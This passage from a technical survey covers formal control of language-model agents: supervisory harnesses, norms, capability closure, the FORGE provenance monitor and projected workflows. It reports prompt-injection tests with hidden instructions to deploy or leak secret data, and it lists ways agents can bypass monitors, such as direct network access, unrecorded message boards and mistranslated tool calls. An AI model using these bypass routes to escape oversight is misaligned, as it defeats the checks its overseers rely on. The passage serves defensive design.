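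Romanovski and Caines therefore add a second condition to controllability. Every controllable joint action that would violate K must contain a controllable part that, at that point, occurs only in joint actions that would violate K. A supervisor can then disable that part without blocking any joint action that K allows. Romanovski and Caines prove that a supervisor producing exactly K exists if and only if K meets both conditions.

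In one example, a shop consists of a customer, a payment counter and a shelf that holds up to three items. The shelf must not be empty when the customer enters the display area. Only one joint action breaks this rule, and the supervisor can prevent it by disabling the customer's part of that action.

If K fails the second condition, the algorithm shrinks it by disabling, at each point, the part that removes the fewest acceptable joint actions. The result is maximal but may not be the only maximal one. In the passage example, the options remove equally many acceptable joint actions, and one robot has to give way. Ramadge and Wonham had already warned that a single best solution may not exist when events are truly simultaneous.

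### A supervisor between a language model and its tools

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies supervisory control to language-model agents. The model proposes a tool call as text, and a program outside the model, called the harness, executes or refuses it. The agent's calls are controllable because the harness can refuse them, while tool results, human decisions and incidents are uncontrollable.

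A Petri net can model the state of the work. It has places, which hold marks, and transitions, which take marks from some places and put marks into others. A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough marks. Each approval is one mark, and a deployment uses it up, so a second deployment needs a second approval. Deployments can therefore never outnumber approvals, however many approvals there are, whereas a finite automaton could enforce this only up to a limit fixed in advance. For the two purchasing agents, the account would hold 100 marks. The first payment of 80 leaves 20, so the harness refuses the second.

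The harness executes a proposed call only if it passes four checks:

- An interface can translate the text into one of the agent's transitions.
- A separate validator accepts the content of the call, for example by comparing a recipient with a list.
- The transition has the marks it needs.
- The supervisor permits it.

Gu and Zhu compute the supervisor by applying the deletion algorithm described above to the markings of the net (the possible distributions of marks). They test it on a net with 20 places and 18 transitions that models an agent preparing a software release. The agent has a patch tested, scanned and approved, then starts the rollout. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze.

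In the first design, a rollout completes by itself once it has started. An incident during the rollout, followed by its completion, leads to a forbidden marking, and neither event is controllable. The algorithm therefore removes every marking with a rollout under way, and no safe supervisor allows any deployment. Robot 1 is in the same position when robot 2 can ask and enter unhindered. If the test verdict and the human review are also uncontrollable, only the six markings in which the task is already over remain, so no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists. Splitting the rollout into two phases, with a separate publish step that the harness can refuse, leaves 30 of the 32 reachable markings and lets the agent deploy.

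The paper's more original part concerns what happens after a refusal. In the classical theory, a disabled event doesn't occur, but a language-model agent gets an error message and tries again, and each attempt uses a call to the model. Gu and Zhu define a supervisor's intrusiveness as the expected number of refusals, or of calls, until the task ends, plus any penalty assigned to the way it ends. A least-intrusive supervisor has the lowest intrusiveness of all safe and nonblocking supervisors.

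The most permissive supervisor need not be the least intrusive. In one example, an agent can reach its goal directly or through a room. It proposes entering the room with probability a, and once inside, the agent proposes a forbidden action with probability b at each attempt. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter, since entering is safe, and needs 1 + a/(1 − b) calls on average. A stricter supervisor that blocks entry needs 1/(1 − a). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the averages are 51 calls and 2 calls. The ratio grows without limit as b approaches 1, and b could be close to 1 if an injected instruction repeatedly leads the agent to propose the forbidden action.

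To find the best supervisor, the designer needs an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action in each marking. Let J(M) be the lowest expected cost from marking M, and let c be the cost of an admitted call, which is 0 when counting refusals and 1 when counting calls. Under some conditions on the estimate, Gu and Zhu prove that the most permissive of the least-intrusive supervisors refuses an otherwise permitted step from M to M′ exactly when

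c + J(M′) > 1 + J(M)

that is, when admitting the step costs more than refusing it. This supervisor only ever adds refusals to the most permissive one, so a wrong estimate can waste calls but can't make the system unsafe. The waste can be large. If the true values in the room example are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the stricter supervisor needs 100 calls where the permissive one needs 2. The theorem also assumes that the agent's proposals depend only on the current marking. Real agents may adapt after a refusal, repeat the same call or give up.

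For the release agent, the theorem determines whether the security scan should come before the tests. Suppose the agent tends to request deployment too early, but only when the tests have run and the scan has not. The least-intrusive supervisor forces the scan to run first if the probability of such a request exceeds 43/60, or about 72%. At 90%, premature requests add about 4.4 refusals per run under the most permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the least-intrusive one. At 98%, the figures are 24.4 and 1.2.

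Gu and Zhu also simulated prompt injection, in which hidden text contains an instruction to deploy immediately. They varied the probability of an injected request from 0 to 50% and ran 10,000 episodes at each setting. With the harness, there were no unauthorized deployments and every task finished, but the harness refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per episode. A classifier that blocks most injected requests still let through unauthorized deployments in about 15% of episodes even without injection, because the agent sometimes deployed too early by itself.

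These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The agent was a script that moved on to the next step after a refusal, so the test doesn't show how a language model would behave. The zero follows from the net, which requires an approval mark for deployment. The simulated injections never reached the supervisor's check.

The safety proof is stronger because it covers every sequence of proposals and therefore any policy, including one an attacker controls. It holds for the running system under four assumptions: the net starts in a marking that matches reality, each real step matches the step in the net, every unsafe real state corresponds to a forbidden marking, and no consequential action bypasses the harness. The harness must also handle proposals one at a time, or two agents could again spend the same balance.

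Most of this burden falls on the interface, which Gu and Zhu call the part most prone to error. If the interface translates a call that deletes the production database into the transition for deleting a test copy, all four checks may pass. An agent that can reach the deployment service from a command line avoids the checks. Sandboxing and keeping credentials away from the agent can block that route, but they can't ensure that someone reports an incident to the harness before it admits the next action. The net also records only which actions occur, in what order and how often, so the supervisor can't distinguish a patch with a hidden backdoor from any other release if the patch passes the tests and a human approves it.

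## Permissions and norms, and why safe permissions can combine unsafely

A supervisor controls agents from outside by disabling events. A designer can also write rules for what each agent may do and decide separately how to get agents to follow them. Multi-agent systems researchers call these rules social laws or norms, while computer security researchers call them permissions or access policies.

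### What a permission structure contains

A permission structure gives each agent i a map P_i from each joint state q to the set P_i(q) of actions that the agent may take there. If the rule depends on the past, the map takes the whole run so far instead of the current state. In the passage, P_1 allows enter_1 in (Waiting, Out) and (Waiting, Waiting) but not in (Waiting, In).

A supervisor is mathematically the same kind of map, from runs to sets of enabled events. But a disabled event can't occur, whereas an agent can still take a forbidden action if nothing stops it. A system with permissions therefore needs two models, one with all the steps the agents can take and one with only the permitted steps. A guarantee proved for the second model holds only while the agents comply. Some joint rules also don't fit this format because they can't be split into individual masks.

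### Social laws

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz began the formal study of social laws for artificial agents in the early 1990s. In their model, a law is a list of constraints, each forbidding an action in every state that meets some condition. The designer also lists the states an agent may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if every agent can get from any of these states to any other with a plan that obeys the law and works whatever the other agents do, as long as they obey it too.

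A useful law must restrict agents enough that they can't spoil each other's plans, but leave each agent enough freedom to have a plan. A law that only forbids entering an occupied passage is insufficient because robot 2 can obey it and stay inside forever, so robot 1 has no plan that guarantees it can enter. At a minimum, the law must also require a robot to leave the passage and determine which robot goes first.

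Shoham and Tennenholtz illustrate the idea with robots on a square grid. One of their laws requires every robot to move one square at each step along the same closed circuit, which passes through every square. The robots can't collide because they all move at once. Each robot can reach every square, but on a 10 by 10 grid it may need 99 steps to reach the square right behind it. A more elaborate law allows much shorter journeys.

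Deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete in general, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Shoham and Tennenholtz identified conditions under which the problem can be solved in polynomial time. As with decentralized supervisors, there may be no single most permissive law. For example, traffic works if everyone drives on the left or if everyone drives on the right, but not if the law lets each driver choose.

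### When some agents do not comply

Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge define a normative system as a set η of forbidden steps, each of which belongs to one agent. If everyone complies, the result is the original transition system without the steps in η. At least one step must remain in every state, so compliance can't cause a deadlock. If only a group C complies, the system loses just the forbidden steps that belong to members of C.

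A normative system is more robust the more non-compliance it can tolerate while its goal still holds. A group of agents C is sufficient if the goal holds whenever at least the members of C comply. In the passage example, the normative system η forbids enter_1 in state (Waiting, In) and enter_2 in state (In, Waiting). Only both robots together are sufficient, because either one could drive in while the other is inside if it ignored the rule.

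A stricter norm can make a system more robust to agents that ignore it, but it leaves some capacity unused. Suppose ten agents share a service that fails if more than five calls run at once, and each agent has at most one call open. The norm is to start a call only when fewer than three are running. If d agents ignore it, up to 3 + d calls can run at once, so the service keeps working even if any two agents defect. If the norm allowed five calls instead, the agents could use the service's full capacity, but a single defector could make it fail.

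When more agents comply with a norm, this only removes possible steps, so it never breaks a safety property. It can break a goal that requires some agent to be able to reach a state, because the removed steps may include the ones that lead there. To show that a group's compliance is sufficient for such a goal, one may have to check every group that contains it, and the number of such groups doubles with each agent outside the original group.

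Counting defectors makes most sense when agents fail independently. Ten agents that run the same language model may all break the norm in the same situation, and a margin for two defectors would then give little protection.

### Blocking a forbidden act or punishing it

In the literature on norms, regimentation means making a forbidden act impossible. The alternative is to let the act happen and then sanction it. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, give the example of an online market that suspends merchants who repeatedly send a consumer unsolicited quotes within a short time.

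As with the harness for tool calls, blocking works whatever the agent's policy is, as long as no forbidden action can bypass it and a program can apply the rule before the action takes effect.

Punishment can deal with violations that are discovered later, but only if the prospect of a sanction changes what the agent does. An agent that maximizes its expected payoff complies if ps > g, where p is the probability of being caught, s is the loss if caught, and g is the gain from the violation. For a learned agent, nobody knows g, and the agent may not weigh gains against expected losses. A reinforcement-learning policy has adapted to the penalties in its training, so a new fine doesn't change the policy if training has ended.

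It is also harder to add a lasting norm to a language-model agent. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that traditional agents act on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, so a designer can add a norm to these directly. A language model uses a fact in its prompt only during the current session, and changing the model itself requires retraining. A sanctioned agent may therefore start its next session without any record of the sanction, unless someone stores it and supplies it again.

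Suspension works on any policy because it stops the agent from acting. But it comes only after the first offence, which may be acceptable for unwanted quotes but not for a collision or a leaked customer record.

### Permissions that depend on history and on other agents

Many rules in organizations depend on who has already done what. Under separation of duty, for example, the agent that requests a payment may not approve it. P_i therefore contains the approval of payment x only after a run in which another agent requested x. A fixed list of allowed actions can't express this, because every agent may request some payments and approve others.

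The rule protects against one dishonest or mistaken person. It protects less well if both agents run the same model, since a text that misleads one may mislead the other. It also depends on reliable identities, because an agent that can start a second agent may be able to use it to approve its own request.

David Brewer and Michael Nash described another history-dependent rule, the Chinese Wall policy, in 1989. It applies to consultants who advise competing companies. The policy groups companies into conflict classes, such as banks or oil companies. A consultant may read file d if every file he has already read belongs either to the same company as d or to a different conflict class. At first he may read any bank's files, but once he has read one bank's files, he may not read any other bank's. With three classes of four companies each, a monitor has to distinguish 5³ = 125 situations for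 each consultant, since he has read about either none or one of the four companies in each class.

This reading rule doesn't stop two consultants from defeating the policy together. Suppose one consultant works for bank A and an oil company, and another works for bank B and the same oil company. If the first copies bank A's figures into the oil company's file, the second can read them, although neither has opened the files of two banks. Brewer and Nash therefore restrict writing as well. A consultant who has read confidential data from two companies may no longer write to either company's files. This prevents this kind of leak, but also much harmless work.

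### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

The consultants' reading permissions were safe individually but not in combination. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a general result of this kind for systems built from capabilities, such as querying a database or sending an email. A rule (S, T) means that once all the capabilities in S are available, those in T become available too. The closure cl(X) of a set of capabilities X is the set obtained by starting with X and repeatedly adding T for every rule whose S is already in the set, until nothing changes. X is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

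Suppose agent A can read customer records (capability a), agent B can send email outside the company (capability b), and the only rule is that a and b together yield f, a leak of customer data. The three closures are:

- cl({a}) = {a}
- cl({b}) = {b}
- cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}

Each agent is safe alone, but the two together can reach f. This illustrates the theorem that the union of two safe sets need not be safe.

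The connection can be much less direct. Spera describes a travel-booking system with twelve capabilities and eight rules. An agent that starts with only the ability to interpret a customer's request gains three more capabilities: searching for flights, searching for hotels and checking visa requirements. An agent that starts with only the ability to retrieve the customer's profile gains nothing. Together they reach all twelve capabilities, including issuing a flight reservation, which takes three rounds of applying the rules. If the company wanted a human to make all reservations, reviewing each agent's closure separately would miss the problem.

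A graph of pairwise links can't express this effect, because a link from u to v means that u alone is enough for v. If f is reachable from {a, b}, some path to f starts at a or at b, so one of the agents could have reached f alone. The designer could add an artificial node for "a and b", but making that node available only when both are present again requires a rule with two conditions.

The theorem does not contradict the earlier result that the lock's safety properties hold in every product that contains it. Those properties concern only events that the lock takes part in and can block. Agent A's safety, by contrast, covers what A can reach alone, not what happens when B contributes b.

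Spera, who works for a company that has a provisional patent on the method, calls the theorem the first formal proof of its kind for AI systems built from capabilities. But he also says that the counterexample is intentionally minimal and that the mathematical observation is not new. Researchers already knew of similar effects in logic programming and Petri nets, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges.

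His further claim that better component design cannot repair the failure is too strong. Suppose the designer chooses one set M whose closure contains nothing forbidden, and gives every agent only capabilities from M. The union of the agents' capabilities also lies in M. Closure is monotone, meaning that adding capabilities never makes it smaller, so the union is safe. The designer can check separately that each agent's capabilities lie in M. The drawback is that if any agent may read customer records, no agent may send email outside the company.

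A designer who doesn't want to accept that trade-off can compute the closure of the union directly. The algorithm keeps a counter for each rule. The counter starts at the number of capabilities the rule needs and drops by one whenever one of them becomes available. When it reaches zero, the rule takes effect. The algorithm runs in time linear in the size of the rule list, so the designer can repeat it whenever an agent or a tool joins the system.

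If the check finds nothing forbidden, no subset of the agents can reach a forbidden capability through the listed rules. But the check is conservative because it assumes that agents can combine all their capabilities, even if they never exchange anything, and that capabilities last forever. It would reject the two robots at the passage, because enter_1 and enter_2 together yield a collision, even though the lock keeps the robots apart. It also cannot represent a payment that uses up part of a balance.

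The result also depends on how complete the list of combinations is. If nobody has thought of the rule that leads from a and b to f, the closure of {a, b} looks harmless. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections of tool use and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. An automatic procedure identified many of these steps, and a planned replication on two further collections was still pending. The figure indicates that joint requirements are common, but it does not measure how often they lead to harm.

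A related problem arose in research on information flow in the 1980s, when Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy a standard definition of information-flow security and still leak secrets once they are connected. For example, two components might hold secret bits s and t and share a random bit r. One publishes whether s differs from r, and the other publishes whether t differs from r. Each announcement alone reveals nothing about the secret bits, but anyone who sees both can work out whether s and t are equal.

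Secrecy requires that for every public output, another possible run has the same output but a different secret. Composition removes runs, which cannot violate a safety property but can break secrecy by eliminating those alternative runs. McCullough also defined a stricter property that composition preserves.

### Checking where an action comes from

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent with access to a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. A monitor that checks each action when the agent proposes it doesn't need to predict the agent's behaviour, but it still needs a rule it can evaluate.

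*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor, called FORGE. It allows or refuses an action based on the action's provenance, meaning the messages, tool results and approvals that may have influenced it, including those from other agents. FORGE records every event as a node in a graph and draws an edge to each later event that may depend on it. A language model's output depends on every message in the history it received. FORGE can miss a violation if the graph lacks an edge, and unnecessary edges can cause it to refuse actions needlessly.

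The designer writes the policy in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. Three rules show the form:

- Deny(x) if ExternalSend(x) and Tainted(x) and HasSecret(x)
- Tainted(x) if UntrustedInput(x)
- Tainted(x) if DependsOn(x, y) and Tainted(y)

Because the last rule itself refers to Tainted, taint spreads along chains of any length. Two similar rules define HasSecret. Suppose one agent reads a confidential file and sends a summary to a second agent, which has read a web page with a hidden instruction and tries to email an outsider. A filter that checks only the second agent's own tool calls misses the confidential file. In FORGE's graph, the email depends on both the file and the web page, so the monitor blocks it. Unlike the closure check, this rule still lets the same agents send other emails.

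Rules can also make an action depend on earlier events. In one case study, a coding agent may publish its changes only after security scans have covered every recent edit. Datalog evaluation always terminates with a unique answer, in time polynomial in the number of recorded facts. If the rules yield both Allow and Deny for an action, FORGE blocks it.

Palumbo and colleagues first tested an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini that had to summarize a document and email the summary. The document contained hidden instructions to send top-secret data to an outsider. With only a prompt that forbade leaks, the agent sent the data in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent the data under any of three policy settings and still completed every harmless task. Five trials with a small, older model are weak evidence of how current models respond to such prompts, but the blocked emails follow from the policy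 itself.

A second test used a system in which several agents query a database of drug labels to assess side effects. To access the database, an agent needed a supervisor's approval in its own session and had to be acting for a user with the right role. The agents made 40 unauthorized accesses in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct with or without it. With FORGE, the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9, because agents had to obtain approval and retry after a refusal.

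Enforcement can also improve results. On a customer-service benchmark where all agents had the company's rules in their prompts, adding FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. One model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. When FORGE refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, so the agent can try to correct its mistake.

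The drawbacks are clearest on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in tool outputs to redirect an agent. The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent that received the user's request again after each batch of tool outputs.

| Additional defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| language model preselects the tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
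| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The strict policy refuses every consequential action once the agent has untrusted text in its context, so a single web page can block most useful work. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether details such as the recipient come from an acceptable source. It almost doubles the number of completed tasks, but still loses about a quarter of the harmless tasks that the agent completes without additional defence. Preselecting tools loses fewer harmless tasks, but more attacks succeed. The attack success rates fall to 0.3% for the strict policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy when counting only attacks that FORGE did not fully block. The remaining cases involve the agent's final text reply, which FORGE did not check in this test.

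Like the harness, FORGE can guarantee compliance only if no relevant action bypasses it and its records match what happened, including which events depend on which. FORGE covers the tool calls of several agent frameworks and two common web libraries, but not, for example, network connections that an agent's code opens directly. Agents can also exchange information through unrecorded channels. Franco and Gershenson cite a recent hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that one of them had opened without authorization. A monitor that did not cover such a board would have no record of the dependencies that run through it.

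### Norms written by language models

FORGE guarantees only compliance with its policy, so an error in the policy's rules can let a harmful action through. A language model can translate written requirements into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues stress that the translation has no formal guarantee. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements.

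Kouvaras and colleagues measured how accurate such translations can be. Their method, genRTEC, produces rules in the Run-Time Event Calculus, a logic language for conditions that hold over time. A rule specifies which event starts or ends a permission, obligation or sanction, and the condition holds in between. A program can apply these rules to a stream of actions and compute who has which permissions at any moment. It can detect, for example, that the chair of a vote closed the ballot before the permitted time.

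The method first explains the language to the model with a few examples, then lists the possible actions and describes the norms one by one in English. The model gets no feedback on its answers. The test covered seven applications, including protocols for negotiation, voting and argumentation, whose handwritten versions have 15, 15 and 24 rules respectively. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each generated every specification five times. For the six applications with suitable data, Kouvaras and colleagues compared the periods during which each condition held under the generated and the handwritten rules.

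In all six, at least one model matched the handwritten version perfectly or almost perfectly. But the best model varied, with Claude perfect on negotiation and voting and GPT-5 perfect on argumentation. A designer without a handwritten version for comparison would not know which model to trust. The English descriptions were unusually precise, with numbered conditions and exact starting and ending events, so ordinary company policies may be harder to translate.

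Some of the errors would matter in a real system. In the voting protocol, Gemini sometimes left out the rule that clears old votes, so they could count again in a later round. In the argumentation protocol, a concession takes effect if it is unobjectionable or if nobody objects to it. Claude sometimes changed this "or" to "and", which made the rule too strict. The same mistake makes a prohibition too lenient. For example, if agents may not send files that are confidential or contain personal data, changing "or" to "and" lets them send any confidential file that contains no personal data. If such cases are rare, the error will barely lower an accuracy score averaged over 100,000 messages.

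## Global protocols divided into one part for each agent

Synchronized products and team automata start from the components and combine them. A designer can instead write the joint behaviour first, as a global protocol, and derive each agent's part from it. Together, the parts should produce exactly the behaviour the protocol allows.

An agent's part is its projection of the protocol. To project a run onto agent i, we delete every event outside the agent's alphabet Σ_i. To project an automaton, we delete the steps labelled with those events and merge the states they connect, because agent i can't tell these states apart. A protocol is realisable if some set of parts produces exactly the protocol's runs and never deadlocks. Projection always yields a part for each agent, but the parts may not have the right joint behaviour.

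Suppose the two robots must take strict turns in the passage, repeating the sequence enter_1, leave_1, enter_2, leave_2. Robot 1's projection repeats enter_1, leave_1, and robot 2's repeats enter_2, leave_2. The product of these projections allows enter_1 followed directly by enter_2, which is a collision. The protocol places leave_1 before enter_2, but the product loses this order because neither robot has both events in its alphabet.

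Adding a shared event called pass, which both robots perform together after each leave event, restores the order. Robot 1's part becomes enter_1, leave_1, pass, pass, and robot 2's becomes pass, enter_2, leave_2, pass. Robot 2 now can't enter until robot 1 has left and joined in the pass event, so the product allows only strict turns.

### When a task splits between two agents

Karimadini and Lin (2009), in *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, work out when projection correctly splits a task into one part for each agent. They call a task automaton decomposable if the product of its projections is bisimilar to it, meaning that each can match every step of the other and continue to do so afterwards. Splitting a task keeps all of its runs but can add new ones, as it did for the robots.

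Their main theorem covers two agents and a deterministic task automaton, in which an event leads from a state to at most one other state. Let e_1 be any private event of agent 1 and e_2 any private event of agent 2. The task is decomposable if and only if it meets four conditions:

- If e_1 and e_2 are both possible in a state, they are possible there in either order.
- Whatever can follow e_1, e_2 from a state can also follow e_2, e_1 from that state, and vice versa. If the task allows one order, it must therefore allow the other.
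- If two runs from the same state have the same first shared event, the task also allows every interleaving of agent 1's share of one run with agent 2's share of the other.
- If an event leads to two different states in one agent's projection, the same continuations are possible from both.

Strict turns without the pass event violate the second condition, because enter_2 may come after leave_1 but not before it.

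For the third condition, suppose two robots meet in a corridor and must both keep left or both keep right. Robot 1 chooses a side, the robots perform a shared event meet, and robot 2 must then choose the same side. Both permitted runs have the same first shared event, so the projections also allow the forbidden run left_1, meet, right_2. The designer can fix this by replacing meet with two shared events, meet_left and meet_right, so that robot 2 learns which side robot 1 chose.

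Karimadini and Lin summarize the conditions this way. If no agent can locally decide the order of two events or choose between them, every outcome must be acceptable globally. For more than two agents, they give a hierarchical procedure and demonstrate it on a team of three robots. If the procedure succeeds, the task is decomposable, but it can also fail on decomposable tasks.

### An agent that nobody informs

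The same problem arises when agents exchange messages and one agent's choice affects the others. Suppose agent A decides what happens to a draft report, and agent C receives no messages. In one branch, A sends "release" to agent B, and C publishes the report. In the other, A sends "withdraw" to B, and C deletes the report.

C's projection is a free choice between publishing and deleting, so the parts together allow A to release the report and C to delete it. No other part for C would work, because C has observed nothing when it acts. If it can publish in one branch, it can also publish in the other. A language model in C's place might often guess correctly, but the protocol is still not realisable.

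One repair is to accept only protocols that satisfy mergeability, which requires that C's parts in the two branches can be combined into a single part that works in both. The strictest version requires the two parts to be identical, as they would be if C archived the report in either case. A looser version lets them differ if C first receives a message from the same sender in both branches, with a label that identifies the branch. For example, if B forwards A's decision to C, C can wait for that message and then publish or delete the report.

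The other repair is to add a message from A to C. This adds one message per decision for each uninformed agent, but there may be no alternative. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, give an example with two agents. A tosses a coin until it comes up tails, and B must perform one step for each toss that comes up heads. B can't observe the coin, so in any correct implementation A has to signal to B whether there is another round.

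An algorithm can also work out which messages to add. *Correct-by-Design Teamwork Plans for Multi-Agent Systems* (Abd Alrahman and Piterman, 2023) gives an example in which three robot arms forward, process and package items. Only the forwarding arm can observe a new item on the tray, but one of the processing arm's rules depends on such arrivals. The algorithm solves the problem as if the team were a single agent, then divides the solution among the arms and adds interactions only where an arm needs them. If the channels between agents are fixed in advance, computing the agents' programs from a joint goal is undecidable except in special cases.

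### Multiparty session types

Multiparty session types use projection to check programs. The designer writes the protocol as a global type, which lists who sends which kind of message to whom, in what order and with what choices. An algorithm projects the global type to a local type for each participant, and a type checker compares each participant's program with its local type. In the repaired example, C's local type specifies that C receives either "release" or "withdraw" from B, so a program for C that handles only "release" fails the check.

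McDermott and Yoshida (2026), in *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types*, distinguish three guarantees that such systems can give:

- Communication safety: no participant receives a message with a label or type of value it doesn't expect.
- Deadlock-freedom: the participants never get stuck waiting for each other's messages.
- Liveness: if a participant wants to communicate with another, the communication eventually happens.

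A bottom-up approach omits the global type and uses a model checker to test whether a given set of local types has the desired property.

A program doesn't have to follow its local type exactly. For example, it may handle additional messages or never send some of the messages the type allows. If senders don't have to wait for receivers, a program can sometimes also send a message earlier than its type lists it. Whether a reordering is safe is undecidable in general, so practical tools accept only some of the safe ones.

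Choreographic programming applies the same idea to whole programs. The programmer writes one program for all participants, and a compiler derives each participant's program from it. In HasChor, a choreographic programming library, a participant that evaluates a condition broadcasts the result so that the others follow the same branch.

The guarantees depend on the projection algorithm, of which there are many. Masters and Yoshida (2026), in *What is a Good Projection?*, note that several papers using common projections contained flawed proofs of type soundness, the result that well-typed programs stay well-typed as they run. Previously, researchers had to prove type soundness anew for each projection and each model of communication. Masters and Yoshida give general criteria for a projection that, if met, guarantee type soundness and deadlock-freedom. Liveness can require further conditions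 on the structure of the global type.

When the criteria hold, the global type can take any step that the local types can take, and the two still correspond afterwards. Whenever the global type can take a step, the local types can take at least one of the steps it allows. The participants therefore never deviate from the protocol and never get stuck while it can continue, but they need not use every option it offers.

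Masters and Yoshida prove that eight projections from the literature meet the criteria and that four do not. They show that, with any of these four, a well-typed system can take a step after which it no longer fits any continuation of the protocol. A system designed with one of them could therefore pass its type check and still be unsafe.

A correct projection can also reject a realisable protocol. The designer can sometimes rewrite the rejected protocol in a form that has the same behaviour and that the algorithm accepts. Masters and Yoshida therefore compare projections by the behaviours they can handle rather than the descriptions they accept. Algorithms that follow a loop through unlimited repetitions handle strictly more protocols than those that work only from the loop's written form.

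### Ordinary programs that call language models

A type checker needs a program for each participant, but a language-model agent's choices don't come from a program that anyone wrote. Bollig and colleagues solve this by using ordinary programs to send and receive all the messages. These programs call a language model only to produce content, such as a plan or a verdict.

The designer describes the whole exchange in a language based on message sequence charts, diagrams with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. The language has five constructs besides the empty workflow:

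- msg A(x) → B(y) sends a value from A to B.
- act A: y = f(x) is a computation by A, such as a model call, a tool call or a human decision.
- P_1; P_2 puts two workflows in sequence.
- if c@B then P_1 else P_2 is a choice that B makes.
- while c@B do P_1 exit P_2 is a loop in which B decides whether there is another round.

The part after @ names the owner, the only agent that evaluates the condition. In the projection of a choice, the owner's program sends the result to every other agent that appears in either branch. Each of these agents waits for the result before continuing with its part of the chosen branch. In a loop, the owner sends a result to every other agent that appears in the loop, before every round and again at the exit. Agents that don't appear in the choice or loop receive nothing.

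No agent has to infer the branch, so projection needs no mergeability check and is defined for every workflow. In the report example, A's program would automatically send A's decision to C. The combined size of the projected programs grows at most in proportion to the length of the workflow times the number of agents. However, the owner sends these control messages even to agents that could have worked out the branch from another message.

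Control messages also keep concurrent work in order. In one example, a planner drafts a plan and decides whether a human should review it. The planner also sends the plan to an executor, and an orchestrator combines the result with any critique. If there is a review, the workflow requires the orchestrator to take the critique before the result. But the executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan, and an orchestrator that processed messages as they arrived would then take the result first. The control message signals that a critique is coming, so the orchestrator waits for it.

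In this workflow, the executor carries out the plan without waiting for the review, even though the review comes earlier in the written protocol. Two steps are certain to happen in the written order only if the same agent performs both or a chain of messages connects them. A designer who wants human approval before execution must therefore make the executor wait for a message that the reviewer sends after approving, and projection preserves this order.

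Bollig and colleagues prove that the projected programs have exactly the same complete runs as the workflow once the control messages are deleted. They also prove that the programs are deadlock-free, meaning that any partial run can continue to a complete one. They checked all the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

The theorem applies to the order of messages, not their content. It holds for any language model because the proof treats each model call as an unknown function and covers both outcomes of every condition. For the two purchasing agents, a workflow can make agent 2 wait to pay until agent 1 has reported the remaining balance, but it can't ensure that agent 1 reports the right figure or that agent 2 stays within it.

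In another example, two language models assess whether a patient has a condition such as sepsis. They exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. If they reach the limit without agreeing, the answer is "unknown". The projection ensures that whenever one program waits for a verdict, the other has a step that sends it, but the models can still agree on a wrong diagnosis.

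The theorem also covers only runs that end. A loop can continue forever if its owner never chooses to exit, because deadlock-freedom only requires that an exit remain possible. If a model call never returns, every agent that needs its result keeps waiting. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work.

Their Python implementation, ZipperGen, runs each agent's program in its own thread and connects the threads with message queues. It can also store the messages, decisions and results in a database, so a restarted workflow continues where it stopped and doesn't ask a human for the same approval again.

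ZipperGen also lets a language model write a workflow while the system is running. ZipperGen checks the workflow's syntax and types, projects it and executes it with the same guarantee. Writing one workflow is easier than writing a separate program for each agent, because the model doesn't have to match every send with a receive in every branch. The new workflow can't access the variables of the one that called it, but its tool calls can still affect things outside the system.

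In one test, models had to split an arithmetic calculation among three calculator agents. One of the two expressions contained a division by zero, which was supposed to make the whole result 0. Each of six models had five runs per expression and up to eight attempts per run to produce a valid workflow. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never succeeded. The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, produced 28 valid workflows in 30 runs. All 28 ran to completion, but only 22 gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs, yet four of its answers were wrong. The incorrect workflows set only the division to 0, which made the total −10. These are older models and the sample is tiny, but projection can't prevent this kind of error.

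### Drafting a protocol and repairing it

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents tools for sending messages and taking locks, and lets them decide when to use these tools. A language model drafts the protocol, and a model checker searches it for faults. ZipperGen, by contrast, does not let a language-model agent decide when to send a message, and its workflow language has no construct for locks.

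The model reads a task description in plain English and lists the agents, the shared resources such as locks, and the channels with the labels each may carry. Then it writes each agent's part as a sequence of steps in PlusCal, a notation that another program translates into the specification language TLA+. An either/or branch represents each decision an agent has to make, such as whether to approve a draft or ask for revisions. The TLA+ model checker, TLC, explores both options in every possible order of the agents' steps, however unlikely an option may be.

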